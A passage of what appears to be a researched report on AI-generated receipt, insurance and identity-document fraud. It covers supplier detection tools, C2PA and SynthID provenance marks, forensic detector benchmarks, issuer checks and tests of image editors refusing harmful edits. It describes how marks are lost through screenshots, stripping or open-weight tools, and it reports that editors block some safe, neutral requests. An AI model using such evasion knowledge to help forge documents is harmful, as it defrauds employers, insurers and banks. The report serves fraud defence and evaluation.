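Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending, built such a check in 24 hours after OpenAI released its 2025 image generator. According to Accounting Today's *Ramp releases tool to detect AI-generated receipts*, the tool at launch searched the file's metadata, not the picture itself, for markers particular to AI generators, and flagged the receipt as a probable fake if it found them. The article does not name the markers, but OpenAI's images already carried C2PA metadata, so a receipt straight from ChatGPT would have had a mark for Ramp to find.

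Ramp's Dave Wieseneck called the tool a first line of defence and compared it to locking the front door, which stops a casual thief but not a professional burglar. Ramp was also looking into analysing the pixels and text, but wanted to be sure this would not flag honest receipts. As more people use AI to clean up images of genuine receipts, "probable fake" will become a less fair description of AI-edited ones.

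SAP Concur's *Fake Receipts 2.0* describes how Verify, the auditing service of one of the largest expense platforms, searches metadata for traces of AI and uses a forensic detector trained on past receipts, including confirmed AI fakes. The Decoder's *AI fuels a new wave of fake receipts, according to SAP Concur* reports the company's caveat that photographing or screenshotting an AI-generated receipt effectively erases the identifying metadata.

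AppZen, another supplier, treats metadata as one check among several. AppZen's *AI-generated fake receipts* says that its software will catch an AI image that contains metadata, and that the software also compares receipts with genuine ones from the same merchant and tests whether the amounts add up. According to The Star's *When it comes to spotting fake receipts, it's AI vs AI*, reprinted from *The New York Times*, AppZen first picks out unusual spending, such as a purchase at an odd hour for someone in that job, and then examines those receipts for signs of a chatbot. If AppZen reads metadata only at the second stage, it might miss the mark on a bill for an ordinary dinner at an ordinary hour.

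Expensify's *The AI-generated fraud threat* lists "metadata consistency across submitted expenses" among its checks. That could include AI marks, but it could also mean comparing dates and places.

Some companies, such as Veryfi, supply checks that others build into their own software. Veryfi relies mainly on a model that analyses the pixels, uses metadata as secondary evidence, and combines the two into a single verdict, "Generated Document". An accounts clerk who sees only that verdict cannot tell whether it came from metadata naming an AI tool or from the model's estimate. The difference matters because an employee can more easily dispute an estimate than a signed record. Veryfi also returns the pixel model's score separately, so a customer's programmers could distinguish the two.

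Taggun's *AI-Generated Receipt and Invoice Detection* does not disclose the detection method and states that the method may change. Suppliers have a reason to keep their methods secret, since forgers can read product manuals. If a supplier does not mention C2PA or SynthID, that is therefore weak evidence that it does not check for them.

The suppliers broadly agree that a flag should prompt further inquiry. Taggun recommends human review before any consequential decision and warns that a flag does not prove AI generation or intent. SAP Concur advises employers to give employees an easy way to explain a flagged receipt. This advice fits the assumption that checkers usually respond to a mark by asking a question, but no supplier publishes how often its customers follow the advice.

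The accountants' body ICAEW gives less technical advice. Its *Expenses fraud* (2025) recommends looking for missing tax and shop numbers and comparing receipts with the employee's diary. It mentions "hidden digital fingerprints" from image generators only in passing. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics, said in November 2025 that he had yet to see an AI receipt that would fool him. A month earlier, SAP Concur's Chris Juneau had told customers not to trust their eyes. Juneau had a product to sell, but Pay may also examine receipts more closely than most people do.

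### Insurance claims

An insurer faces the same problem with a photograph of a dented car. In *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), the law firm Debevoise lists possible defences: several photographs from different angles with an object for scale, AI-detection software, native files or posted originals, live video inspection, and more in-person visits. The list does not mention provenance marks.

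Requiring native files, meaning files exactly as the camera or program saved them, would still help insurers that check for marks, because signed metadata would be more likely to reach them. It would not stop a claimant who photographs an AI picture on a screen, since the native file of that photograph comes from a real camera. Live video is harder to evade because an adjuster can tell the claimant to walk around the car, and the marks on the first photograph no longer matter.

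Verisk, which supplies claims data and fraud checks to insurers, announced an alert for AI-generated or manipulated pictures in June 2026 (Verisk, 2026) and released new rules for its image-metadata check in October. Verisk does not say in its announcements whether the rules look for Content Credentials.

Less information is available on Britain. SAS's *The new face of insurance fraud?* says that insurers are spending hundreds of thousands of pounds trying to detect doctored images, but SAS sells software for that purpose. No British insurer seems to have said publicly that it reads provenance marks.

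*AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (Insurance Business, October 2026) reported that Australian insurers thought their defences had not kept pace with doctored photographs and invented paperwork. The Insurance Council of Australia had already announced a national fraud-detection platform with the technology companies EXL and Shift Technology. According to ITIJ, insurers will use it to share fraud patterns, receive alerts and run joint investigations, starting with motor insurance. These functions compare claims with one another and don't depend on provenance marks.

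That choice makes sense if Andrew Gill, who leads the council's work against fraud, is right about the main threat. In Insurance Business' *Sword of Damocles falls*, Gill argues that the more pressing problem is mundane fraud, in which criminals submit the same vehicles, damage photographs and injury claims to several insurers. A reused photograph may be genuine, so a mark reader would correctly find no sign of AI in it even though the claim is false.

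An insurer that finds a mark on a photograph of a dent still doesn't know whether the claimant asked AI to enlarge the dent or only to remove a reflection. Most property policies have conditions that can void cover if the customer intentionally misrepresents something important, but Debevoise notes that the insurer has to prove intent, and that a total denial can bring a dispute if part of the loss is real. When the proof is not definitive, insurers often pay the undisputed amount and refuse the inflated part. Somebody has to inspect the car to know which part is inflated, so the mark mainly helps the insurer here to decide which cars to inspect.

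### Banks and identity checks

Banks ask for pay slips, bank statements and utility bills when customers open accounts or apply for loans. American Banker's *'This is an arms race'* describes how Bankwell Bank in Connecticut examines these documents. Its tools look for inconsistencies in metadata and formatting, other software checks whether the customer's identity, device and transaction history are consistent, and people review anything that seems off. The bank declined to name the products. It had not seen a huge rise in AI fakes, although fraudulent documents in general had improved.

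No bank or financial regulator appears to have said publicly that it reads C2PA records or SynthID watermarks. Some may check for them through a supplier without disclosing it, but there is no public evidence of a routine check that supporters of marking could rely on.

Informal metadata checks can be fragile. Inscribe, which analyses documents for banks and other lenders, counted fewer AI-generated documents in August and September 2025. *2026 State of Document Fraud* (Burke and Burke, 2026) attributes the dip partly to seasonal factors and partly to changes in the metadata that AI tools produced, which temporarily reduced what Inscribe could detect. Social platforms similarly missed labels because they looked for AI records in the wrong place. A stable standard such as C2PA should reduce this problem, as long as checkers read the whole standard and not just a few familiar traces.

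Burke and Burke also describe a bank statement from which someone had deliberately stripped the digital watermarks, though they do not say which ones. Inscribe caught it because the same three digits kept recurring in the transaction descriptions, a pattern that a reviewer reading the page would almost certainly have missed. One case is not enough to tell how many forgers remove marks, but it shows that some people who forge financial documents know about them.

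Microblink's *What to Know About Digital Watermarks and Identity Verification* (August 2026) says that a watermark reader may help if a fraudster uploads the original file of an AI-made identity document, but that photographing the document on a screen or in print could destroy the watermark. Microblink, which sells identity checks, treats a watermark as one signal among many and does not say which watermarks it reads, if any.

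OCR Studio, a rival, uses a forensic detector instead. According to Biometric Update's *OCR Studio expands KYC fraud detection for AI-generated identity documents*, the software examines an image's structure for low-level traces of generators such as ChatGPT, Grok and Midjourney.

Refusals may also make marks less useful for identity documents. If mainstream services refuse most requests for these documents, as ChatGPT did with a driver's licence in the Axios test, successful forgers will more often have used tools that add no marks. A bank could then detect every mark and still find few forged licences.

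### Sending the altered bill to OpenAI's checker

Until recently, organisations had few ways to automate the search for watermarks. On 31 July 2026, OpenAI began to let them build its provenance checks into their own software. Expense software can now submit a receipt for checking as soon as an employee uploads it, which saves the clerk much of the work.

OpenAI's *Content provenance* describes the service, called the Content Provenance API. (An API is a way for one program to send requests to another.) The expense software sends an image and gets back two results, one for C2PA metadata and one for the SynthID watermark, each marked "detected" or "not_detected". The service doesn't combine them into an overall verdict.

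The C2PA result also describes the record as trusted, valid, invalid or not present. The outcome is "detected" only if the record is trusted or valid, lists OpenAI as the issuer, and includes an AI-generation action. The result also gives the model and the time of generation when these are available. The SynthID result has fields for both too, but they may be empty.

The diner used ChatGPT to change the restaurant bill from 42 to 142 euros. If the diner submits the file as ChatGPT produced it and the expense software leaves it intact, the C2PA outcome should be "detected", assuming that OpenAI's service counts the edit as an AI-generation action. The SynthID outcome will probably be "detected" too, although in OpenAI's own sample response the service finds the metadata but not the watermark.

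If the diner submits a screenshot, the C2PA record is gone, but SynthID may survive. The table gives these and a few related possibilities.

| File that the employer receives | C2PA result | SynthID result | What the clerk learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original altered bill | Detected, perhaps with model and time | Detected | An OpenAI tool processed the picture |
| Original altered bill, but the watermark is missing or too weak | Detected, perhaps with model and time | Not detected | The same, from the metadata alone |
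| Altered bill changed again in a paint program | Not detected; record invalid or not present | Detected or not detected | At most, that an OpenAI tool processed the picture |
| Screenshot in which the watermark survives | Not detected; record not present | Detected | An OpenAI tool processed the picture |
| Screenshot in which the watermark is lost | Not detected; record not present | Not detected | Nothing |
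| Ordinary photograph of the genuine 42-euro bill | Not detected; record not present | Not detected | Nothing |
| Bill altered with another company's AI tool | Not detected, though the result may name the issuer | Not detected | Nothing from the outcomes; an issuer's name may suggest another reader |

A check that fails to find the mark in a screenshot returns "not_detected", the same result as a check of a genuine photograph. OpenAI warns that this result does not prove that a picture is human-made, or even that OpenAI's tools did not make it. An expense program that turned "not_detected" into a green tick would give forgers a benefit they did not have before.

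The last row is a serious limit because the service checks only OpenAI's signals, even though other companies use SynthID too. To cover Google's tools, an employer would need another reader, and the terms of Google's public site forbid bulk checking. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, if half of the forgers used OpenAI's tools, automatic checks of every receipt would stop about 28 percent of forgeries, compared with 57 percent if every mark were checked. That is still far more than 11 percent.

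When the service detects a mark, the recorded time can help the clerk decide what to ask. Suppose the dinner was on Tuesday and, according to the record, an OpenAI model generated the picture on Friday, ten minutes before the employee filed the claim. An employee who only removed a shadow would have a similar record, but may still have the original photograph, which will show the same total. The dishonest diner's original shows 42 euros instead of the total claimed. Asking for the original is therefore fair and takes little effort, although someone determined enough could forge that too. OpenAI's documentation also recommends human review when the stakes are high.

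Large suppliers would also have to negotiate access. The documentation describes the rate limits as "strict" without giving a number, and says organisations can apply for higher ones. The Decoder reports that SAP Concur performs more than 80 million compliance reviews a month. At one request per review, that would average about 31 requests a second. The company could send only receipts that looked suspicious for other reasons, but it would then again miss marked receipts that looked ordinary.

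Banks have a different problem, because many of their customers' documents are PDFs. The API accepts PNG, JPEG, WebP and GIF images by default, but not PDFs. OpenAI's public website does accept them, one file at a time. A chatbot can also write a program that lays out a bank statement as a PDF without using an image generator. Veryfi warns that its pixel model and metadata check may both miss such files. A bank that used any outside checker would also have to send it customers' financial records, which might be harder to approve than sending a restaurant bill.

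### What the fraud figures measure

Companies that sell expense software or fraud detection supply most of the figures on AI document fraud. They see far more receipts than anyone else, but they also gain customers when finance managers worry about fraud. The table separates what they counted from what headlines sometimes suggest.

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AppZen, September 2025 | About 14%, against none a year before | AI-generated share of fraudulent documents |
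| AppZen, mid-May 2026 | 70.8%, against 0% in March 2025 | AI-generated share of the fake documents it flagged |
| Ramp, 2025 | More than $1 million in 90 days | Fraudulent invoices that its software flagged, however people made them |
| SAP Concur, 2025 | About 1% | Reviewed receipts that it flagged as possibly AI-generated |
| Expensify, 2025 | Hundreds a month out of millions | AI-generated receipts it detected |
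| Burke and Burke, 2025 | Under 5% | AI-generated share of the fraudulent documents that Inscribe detected |

Ramp's figure is the easiest to misread. News reports often place it beside AppZen's percentages, but it came from a tool for paying suppliers' invoices, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026). The reports do not say that AI made those invoices.

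The zeros in AppZen's figures may be undercounts. AppZen began building a tool to detect chatbot-made receipts only after OpenAI released its image generator in late March 2025, so some earlier AI fakes may have passed unrecognised. But the rise is too large for missed fakes to explain all of it.

SAP Concur and Expensify differ greatly. Even 999 detections out of two million receipts would be only 0.05 percent, a twentieth of SAP Concur's rate. The companies have different customers, and SAP Concur counts receipts that are "potentially" AI-generated. Suppose that its software catches 90 percent of AI fakes and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of other receipts. If π is the true share of AI fakes, then

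0.9π + 0.005(1 − π) = 0.01

which gives a π of about 0.56 percent. If the software wrongly flags 0.9 percent instead, π falls to about 0.11 percent. So a small change in the false-alarm rate, which SAP Concur does not give alongside the figure, changes the answer fivefold.

SAP Concur says that AI is changing how people commit expense fraud without making it more frequent. AppZen's figures suggest otherwise. The Star reports that about 30 percent of the fraudulent receipts AppZen caught in 2025 came from chatbots, and that the total it caught had grown by about 30 percent since May 2024. For every 100 fakes in the earlier period, there were then 130, of which 39 came from chatbots and 91 from older methods. If AppZen's customers and its ability to detect fraud had stayed the same, AI would have replaced about 9 older fakes and added 30 new ones. But its detection had improved, so some of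 those 30 may be fakes that it would previously have missed. (The 30 percent is higher than the 14 percent in the table, possibly because one counts receipts and the other all documents.)

This disagreement matters because refusing forgers should prevent more fraud if AI is creating new ones. If AI only replaces templates and paint programs, most refused forgers will go back to those tools. Mason Wilder, research director of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, told *The New York Times*, without giving numbers, that members had reported an increase caused by AI, which supports the view that AI is creating new forgers.

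AppZen's newer figures come from 1,471 AI-generated receipts that 745 employees at 174 companies submitted to claim a total of $148,143. That is about $100 a receipt, compared with $182 for the older template fakes. PYMNTS's headline wrongly presents AppZen's 70.8 percent as a share of all expense fraud, which also includes real receipts submitted for private expenses such as dinners.

In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, AppZen's technology chief says that fakes remain an "extremely small percentage" of all receipts. But some employees submit them repeatedly. One submitted 45 fakes averaging just under $50, and the largest total for one person was the equivalent of $12,900. Some people also add forged scanning watermarks to make their files look like scans of paper documents, so employers that come to trust one kind of mark should expect people to imitate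 it.

AI may be less dominant in lending. Burke and Burke report that Inscribe flagged about 6 percent of all documents as fraudulent in 2025, and that AI had generated fewer than 5 percent of those. AI-generated documents were therefore under 0.3 percent of the total. Templates, sold online for as little as $10, still produced two to three times as many fakes as AI in the first half of 2026. But these figures leave out genuine documents edited with AI, the case this report has followed. Burke and Burke consider these a greater risk than documents AI generated from scratch, but say they cannot yet measure how common such edits are.

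Surveys can reach people whom no detector caught. *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 workers in the United States and Britain, commissioned by Emburse, another expense-software company. According to Business Wire, 19 percent of the American workers had used AI to invent a purchase, 15 percent to raise the value of a real one (essentially what the dishonest diner does), and 6 percent to replace a lost receipt for a genuine purchase.

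Those numbers are hard to reconcile with AppZen's 745 employees at 174 companies, about four per company. PYMNTS does not say over what period AppZen counted them, and many people in the survey may have made only one fake. Even so, either the detectors miss a great deal or the survey greatly overstates how common faking is, and quite possibly both.

The survey offers limited evidence about whether fake receipts carry marks. Of the Americans who had made fake receipts with AI, 40 percent used tools their employer paid for. These are probably mainstream tools, which increasingly mark their output. But 9 percent of respondents said they had built their own AI tools to do this. Some of those tools may use a mainstream model that adds marks, while others may run open-weight models that add none.

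None of the figures includes forgeries that went undetected, which affects the percentages as well as the totals. AppZen's 1,471 AI fakes were 70.8 percent of the fakes it flagged, so there were about 607 others. AI's true share would be about 57 percent if AppZen caught 90 percent of the AI fakes and half of the others, and about 81 percent if those detection rates were reversed.

The companies also do not say how many of the forgeries they caught carried a provenance mark, and their published cases do not show this either. AppZen once found a batch of AI-generated hotel and flight receipts for Bangkok, a city the employee had not visited, but The Star does not say what first raised suspicion. In Inscribe's bank statement case, the forger had removed the marks. Ramp's metadata tool presumably caught some marked receipts, but Accounting Today describes no particular one. SynthID's documented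 successes are still mainly in identifying fake news pictures, such as the one of Mitch McConnell in hospital.

A supplier could estimate how often fakes carry marks by running the original files of its known fakes through OpenAI's checker. It should start with fakes that it caught without using metadata, for example because a card statement showed a smaller payment. Fakes caught through metadata all had a mark, so including them would make marks look more common than they are. Like any record of detected fraud, this sample would still underrepresent forgers who remove marks.

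## Other ways to catch a forged document, and how they compare with marks

A checker who finds no mark on a bill can still test it. Software can search the pixels for traces of editing, a clerk can look for contradictions in the text, and an employer can compare the bill with a record the diner never handled. The better these methods work, the less it matters whether an AI editor marks its output or refuses the edit.

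### Why a changed digit is hard to find

Any part of a fully AI-generated street scene may contain traces of the generator, but when AI changes only the total on a receipt, almost all of the picture can still be genuine. In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AI to change one field, such as a price, a date or a phone number, in each of 4,061 real receipts and forms. The changed field covered a median of 0.92 percent of the picture.

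In one study, researchers cut out the area around a field, sent it to an AI editor (usually Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image), and pasted only the new field back into the original. Each edit cost about one cent. Copying a digit from elsewhere on the page in a paint program leaves a duplicated patch, and often a seam where the compression differs. An AI editor instead draws a new digit whose fine noise closely matches its surroundings, so older detectors have little to find. The pasted field probably also contains too little of Google's SynthID watermark for a mark reader to detect, although the study did not test this.

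Many detectors also handle documents badly because they were designed for photographs. Some examine only a square from the middle of the picture, so they can miss the total on a bill, which is usually near the bottom. Others shrink the picture first. TruFor, a leading detector, worked on pictures reduced to 1,024 pixels a side, so the largest forms in AIForge-Doc, 7,016 pixels high, shrank to about a seventh of their size.

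A detector may locate an alteration but not flag it. *DOCFORGE-BENCH* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors on eight sets of forged documents without retraining them. The detectors often gave altered pixels higher scores than genuine ones, but the scores rarely crossed the standard threshold, which suits photographs with 10 to 30 percent of their pixels changed. In these documents, the share was 0.27 to 4.17 percent. In some of the more promising cases, resetting the threshold using ten sample documents closed 39 to 55 percent of the gap to the best possible threshold.

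However, lowering the threshold also causes more false alarms. Suppose a detector finds every altered pixel but wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. If 20 percent of the picture has changed, 93 percent of the flagged pixels are truly altered. If only 0.9 percent has changed, just 31 percent are, and the new digit is hard to pick out among the false alarms.

### How well detectors do on documents

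Wu, Zhou and colleagues tested three detectors on 812 of their forgeries and the 812 originals. They reported the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random forgery as more suspicious than a random genuine document. Guessing scores 0.5. TruFor scored 0.751. DocTamper, a detector trained on conventional document forgeries, scored 0.563, compared with 0.98 on its own test data. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which judged each picture directly, scored 0.509.

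The forgeries have since become harder to detect. In that February study, the researchers rejected OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 because it produced blurry and mismatched digits. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a later test with more than 3,000 forgeries made by GPT-Image-1's successor, GPT-Image-2. TruFor's score fell to 0.599, and people spotted the fakes 50.1 percent of the time.

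Detectors can also do worse on documents than on other photographs when the whole image is regenerated, not just a small part. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared 545 photographs of documents with 545 of other things. Both groups went through the same image generators, which redrew the whole picture, and then to six detectors. Each detector's threshold was set to wrongly flag 5 percent of real pictures. DDA, the strongest of the six, caught 73 percent of the fake ordinary photographs but 59 percent of the fake documents. Across all six, the average AUC was about 7 points lower for documents.

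Blank paper seems to be one cause. When Fu and colleagues gave DDA only crops without text, it caught 45 percent of the fakes, compared with 63 percent for crops full of text. They therefore trained a detector on documents and had it examine the area with the most text. The table shows its accuracy on AI edits to fields such as dates and amounts, beside the highest score among nine existing detectors. Half of the pictures were real, so guessing would score 50 percent.

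| AI editor | Original document | Best existing detector | Detector trained on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 4.5 | Photographed | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | Photographed | 82.2% | 97.3% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | Photographed | 54.5% | 93.5% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Photographed | 54.9% | 60.6% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | Digital file | 50.1% | 65.6% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Digital file | 51.1% | 50.0% |

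Training on documents helps, and larger training sets are appearing. *Detect Any AI Counterfeited Text Image* (Qu, 2026) presents one with hundreds of times more real and altered text images than earlier sets. But accuracy still depends heavily on the editor. The hardest case in the table is Google's Nano Banana 2, whose output should carry Google's SynthID mark, so a mark reader could help most where the forensic detectors fail. A forger can run open-weight versions of Qwen and FLUX without marks, but the trained detector did much better on those editors, at least on photographed documents.

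False alarms remain a serious problem. Of the 1,000,000 receipts in the earlier example, 5,000 were AI forgeries. A detector that caught 59 percent of those and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest would flag 2,950 forgeries and 49,750 honest receipts. The share of flagged receipts that were forged would be

2,950 / (2,950 + 49,750) = 0.056

or about one in 18, compared with one in seven for the mark reader. The mark reader also flagged only honest employees who had used AI, whereas this detector would flag people who had merely photographed a receipt.

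Some employees who used AI to remove a shadow would be flagged too. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues) reports that tools that locate edits work when somebody has pasted a change into a picture but struggle when AI has redrawn all of it, while tools that recognise a redrawn picture cannot locate the edit. A clerk would therefore learn that AI had processed the bill, which a watermark could also have shown, but not whether AI had changed the total.

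### Looking for contradictions

The contents of a document can reveal a forgery that looks perfect. If the diner forgets to raise the price of a dish, the items on the bill won't add up to 142 euros. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) gives other examples, such as checking whether an office was open on the day it supposedly issued a document, or whether a document number is already in the database. Software can also compare the text stored in a PDF with the text visible on the page. In *Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection*, Millet, Valade and colleagues (2026) tried this and several other checks on French medical certificates.

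People may not notice such contradictions. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) hired three people who had reviewed loan applications before. Each received a package of bank statements, pay slips and tax forms in which AI agents had replaced the real owner's identity with that of an invented applicant. The reviewers did not know about the edits. The researchers deliberately kept some mismatched account and taxpayer numbers that the editing had left.

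Reviewers raised a concern that an actual edit had caused in only 14 of 132 judgements (10.6 percent), and all 14 involved mismatched numbers. They caught 9 of the 23 files that contradicted themselves, 5 of the 78 that contradicted only another file in the package, and none of the 31 without a mismatch. Several comments about odd backgrounds or cropped transactions described features also present in the genuine statements.

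This is a very small study, and it included no genuine files, so it could not measure false alarms. The reviewers earned only $25 or $30 for 42 to 47 files, about 50 to 70 cents a file, so a bank's own staff might take more care. Still, a program can easily compare numbers across 47 files, which is tedious for a person. The AI agents changed the text inside the PDFs directly, without an image generator, so an image editor could not have marked or refused these forgeries.

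A researcher at Scam.ai, which sells fraud detection, worked on this study, AIForge-Doc and DOCFORGE-BENCH. This is one reason for some caution, because the company benefits if people believe existing defences are weak. But Fu and colleagues, who work mainly at Chinese universities and the technology company Baidu, also found existing detectors unreliable.

### Identity documents have more to copy

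A passport or driving licence has features that a restaurant bill lacks, such as tiny text, engraved portraits and holograms. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) asked a range of image models to invent identity documents, swap portraits, add text, and make a flat template look like a photograph of a card on a table. The models reproduced the layout and colours, but they smoothed out fine security patterns, garbled the tiny text and gave portraits an even, digital texture instead of the marks of real printing. Vinogradov concludes that people may overestimate the risk of forgeries that would fool a document expert.

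Most of the models were open-source, though the tests included Google's Nano Banana Pro. The study relies on one person's inspection of selected examples and gives no detection rates. Newer models have probably overcome some of the faults, especially bad lettering, since AI editors can now change a number on a receipt convincingly. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity-document forgery, says that recent text editors learn to match the font, spacing and background. It is less clear that they can reproduce microtext and engraving. A June 2026 audit of fake identity documents, covered with the tests of refusal below, is more useful for judging what services will make than what an expert would accept.

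A forger may not have to fool an expert. Vinogradov points out that blur, compression and poor light hide the details that expose a fake. A bank that accepts a blurry photograph loses most of the card's built-in protection. Singapore's financial regulator recommends asking for a short video in which the customer tilts the document, so that the bank can check whether the hologram changes as it should.

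Some sellers of fake documents apparently don't use generative AI. Samples from one underground service, VerifTools, contained traces of ordinary image-editing software, and Vinogradov thinks the service fills in ready-made templates. AI companies could mark every fake licence their tools produce, or refuse to produce any, without affecting that business.

### Marking the genuine document

A forger has an incentive to remove an AI company's mark. If the restaurant marks the genuine bill instead, the forger needs the mark to survive, because a checker who knows that every bill from that restaurant carries a mark can question a bill without one.

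The simplest version is a digital signature. The issuer computes a hash of the file and signs it with a private key, much as C2PA software does. If the file is changed later, it no longer matches the signed hash. This works for a certificate that an employer receives as the original file, but not for a photograph of a paper bill. For paper, the issuer can sign the important facts and print them with the signature in a machine-readable code.

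Austria has required such codes on cash-register receipts since 2017. Each includes the date, the amounts by tax rate and a signature. If the 42-euro bill came from a restaurant in Vienna, the diner could change the printed total to 142, but the amounts in the code would still add up to 42. To make a new valid code, the diner would need the key used to sign the restaurant's receipts. If the AI editor garbled the code while redrawing the picture, the clerk could ask for a clearer copy. However, the code does not show who ate the dinner, so an employee could still claim for a genuine receipt that a stranger left on the table.

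A watermark can also show where someone changed the page. *VeriOrigin* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hides two signals in a genuine picture, a 100-bit message that can identify the source and a faint pattern. An edit destroys the pattern wherever it is made, so the software can outline the altered area.

In the document test, they took 100 pages from AIForge-Doc, added both signals to the genuine versions and then pasted in the forged fields, which covered a median of 0.8 percent of the page. On clean pictures the software located the edits with an F1 score of 0.955. This score combines precision P, the share of flagged pixels that are truly altered, with recall R, the share of altered pixels that the software flags:

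F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A field that covers 0.8 percent of one of these pictures has about 2,100 pixels. If the software flags 2,100 pixels and 2,005 of them are in the field, precision, recall and F1 are all about 0.955. EditGuard, an earlier watermark of the same kind, scored 0.812.

The result does not hold after ordinary JPEG compression. At quality 90, where most people would not notice the compression, the F1 score fell to 0.319, and at quality 70 it fell to 0.139. The message was much more robust, with 98.5 percent of its bits correct at quality 90. A checker might therefore learn who issued a compressed page but not which number had changed.

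Chen and colleagues also shrank every page to 512 by 512 pixels. At that resolution, a digit two millimetres high on an A4 page would be only three or four pixels tall, so the test is weak evidence of how the software would perform on full-size documents. The test also didn't include pages that an AI editor had completely redrawn, or pages that had been printed and photographed. The F1 score measures performance on forged pages, so it does not show how often the software would wrongly outline an edit on an untouched page.

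The larger obstacle is adoption, because millions of businesses issue receipts, whereas a few companies make most of the popular AI image tools. Austria could require signatures on receipts because cash registers were already subject to tax law. Even if a university started signing its new degree certificates, employers would still have to accept unsigned ones from older graduates for decades.

### Checking with the issuer

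An issuer check verifies a document with whoever issued it, or against a record the submitter does not control. The result does not depend on which tool made the forgery or how good the forgery looks.

The most useful record for checking the restaurant bill is the card payment. An employer can get company-card transactions directly from the card provider and see that the restaurant received 42 euros. The employer pays the card bill itself, so the employee can't claim 100 euros back. If employees pay with their own cards, the employer can ask for a statement, but an emailed statement is another picture or PDF that the employee could alter. Confirmation from the bank, with the employee's consent, would be much stronger evidence. If the employee paid in cash, the employer has to ask the restaurant, which may not answer.

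A checker can compare a driving licence with the issuing authority's record. British drivers, for example, can generate a code that lets an employer or car-hire company view their licence details online. Forging a picture of a licence does not add a driver to that database. But a matching record shows only that the licence exists, so the checker must still confirm that the person presenting it is its holder.

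A modern passport allows a similar check without a call to the issuer. The checker's phone or reader uses details printed in the passport to unlock its chip, then reads the holder's name, date of birth and photograph. The issuing state has digitally signed this information, so the reader can detect any change to it. Many chips also let the reader check that they are not copies. Editing a photograph of the passport does not alter the data on the chip, but the check requires the real passport and a person whose face matches the chip's photograph.

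Issuer checks can also raise false alarms. A card payment may include a tip that is not on the bill, a currency conversion can change the amount, and a licence database may hold someone's former name. These mismatches are usually easier to explain than a suspicion score, because both sides can see what differs.

The table compares the methods. Costs vary too much between organisations for a single figure, so it shows where the expense falls.

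| Method | Who must act | What the forger controls | Typical false alarm | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI provenance mark | AI company and checker | Which tool to use, and whether the mark survives | Honest use of AI to clean up a picture | Connecting to several companies' readers |
| Forensic detector | Checker | Which tool to use, and the quality of the copy | Ordinary picture that happens to look suspicious | Retraining, and following up many alarms |
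| Issuer's mark | Issuer and checker | Which issuer to imitate, and the quality of the copy | Genuine page damaged by compression | Equipping every issuer |
| Issuer check | Checker and whoever holds the record | How to pay, or which issuer to name | Tip, changed name or outdated record | Small if automatic, large if somebody has to phone |

Issuer checks reduce the value of both marks and refusals. In the bill example, marks stopped 11 of every 100 forgeries and refusal stopped 34. If the employer introduced company cards and this made 60 of those 100 forgeries impossible, marks would stop only 4 or 5 of the remaining 40, and refusal about 14. The cards would probably prevent fewer than 60, because some dishonest diners would find a reason to pay in cash.

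Many pictures have no issuer, however, and nobody keeps an official record of a broken vase or a dented car. A shop or insurer can inspect the object, but that may cost more than a small claim is worth. Otherwise, it can rely on marks and forensic detectors.

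## Tests of refusal: what editing services decline, what they miss and what honest users lose

A shop that receives a faked picture of a broken vase has no issuer to check it with, so it would be better off if the AI editor had refused to add the cracks. In the restaurant-bill example, we guessed that a service refuses 85 percent of forgers. Refusal rates in tests of real services range from zero to almost 90 percent, depending largely on whether the user admits to a harmful purpose.

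### Harmful pictures and harmful instructions

The most systematic test comes from *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, EditSafetyBench, uses 660 pictures from an existing collection, with 30 unsafe and 30 safe pictures in each of 11 risk categories such as violence, hate, sexual content and politics. The researchers picked the unsafe pictures that an automated moderation tool had scored as riskiest and the safe ones it had scored as least risky, so the benchmark mostly leaves out borderline cases.

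They paired every picture with the same nine instructions, for a total of 5,940 pairs. Three instructions were neutral requests to improve the quality, adjust the brightness or crop the picture. Three were requests to reduce harm, for example by blurring private or disturbing details. The last three were open requests to increase harm, for example by adding unsafe content.

The researchers sent all the pairs to Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT Image and Qwen, an image editor from the Chinese company Alibaba. They tested Qwen both through Alibaba's online service and by running the open-weight model behind it on their own hardware. The table shows the share of requests each system blocked, including errors that persisted after retries.

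| Picture | Instruction | Gemini | GPT | Qwen online | Qwen run locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Safe | Reduce harm | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Safe | Openly harmful | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Unsafe | Reduce harm | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Unsafe | Openly harmful | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% | 0% |

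Overall, Gemini blocked 87.1 percent of the openly harmful edits and GPT blocked 81.6 percent. Whether the picture was safe made almost no difference for those edits. The specific wording may have mattered, since GPT blocked every request that used one of the harmful instructions but allowed a third of those that used another, which the moderation tool rated as equally risky.

A high blocking rate is not always good, however. If someone asks an editor to emphasise the unsafe content in a photograph that has none, the output may well be harmless. Yang and colleagues recorded only whether the service returned a picture, not what the picture showed.

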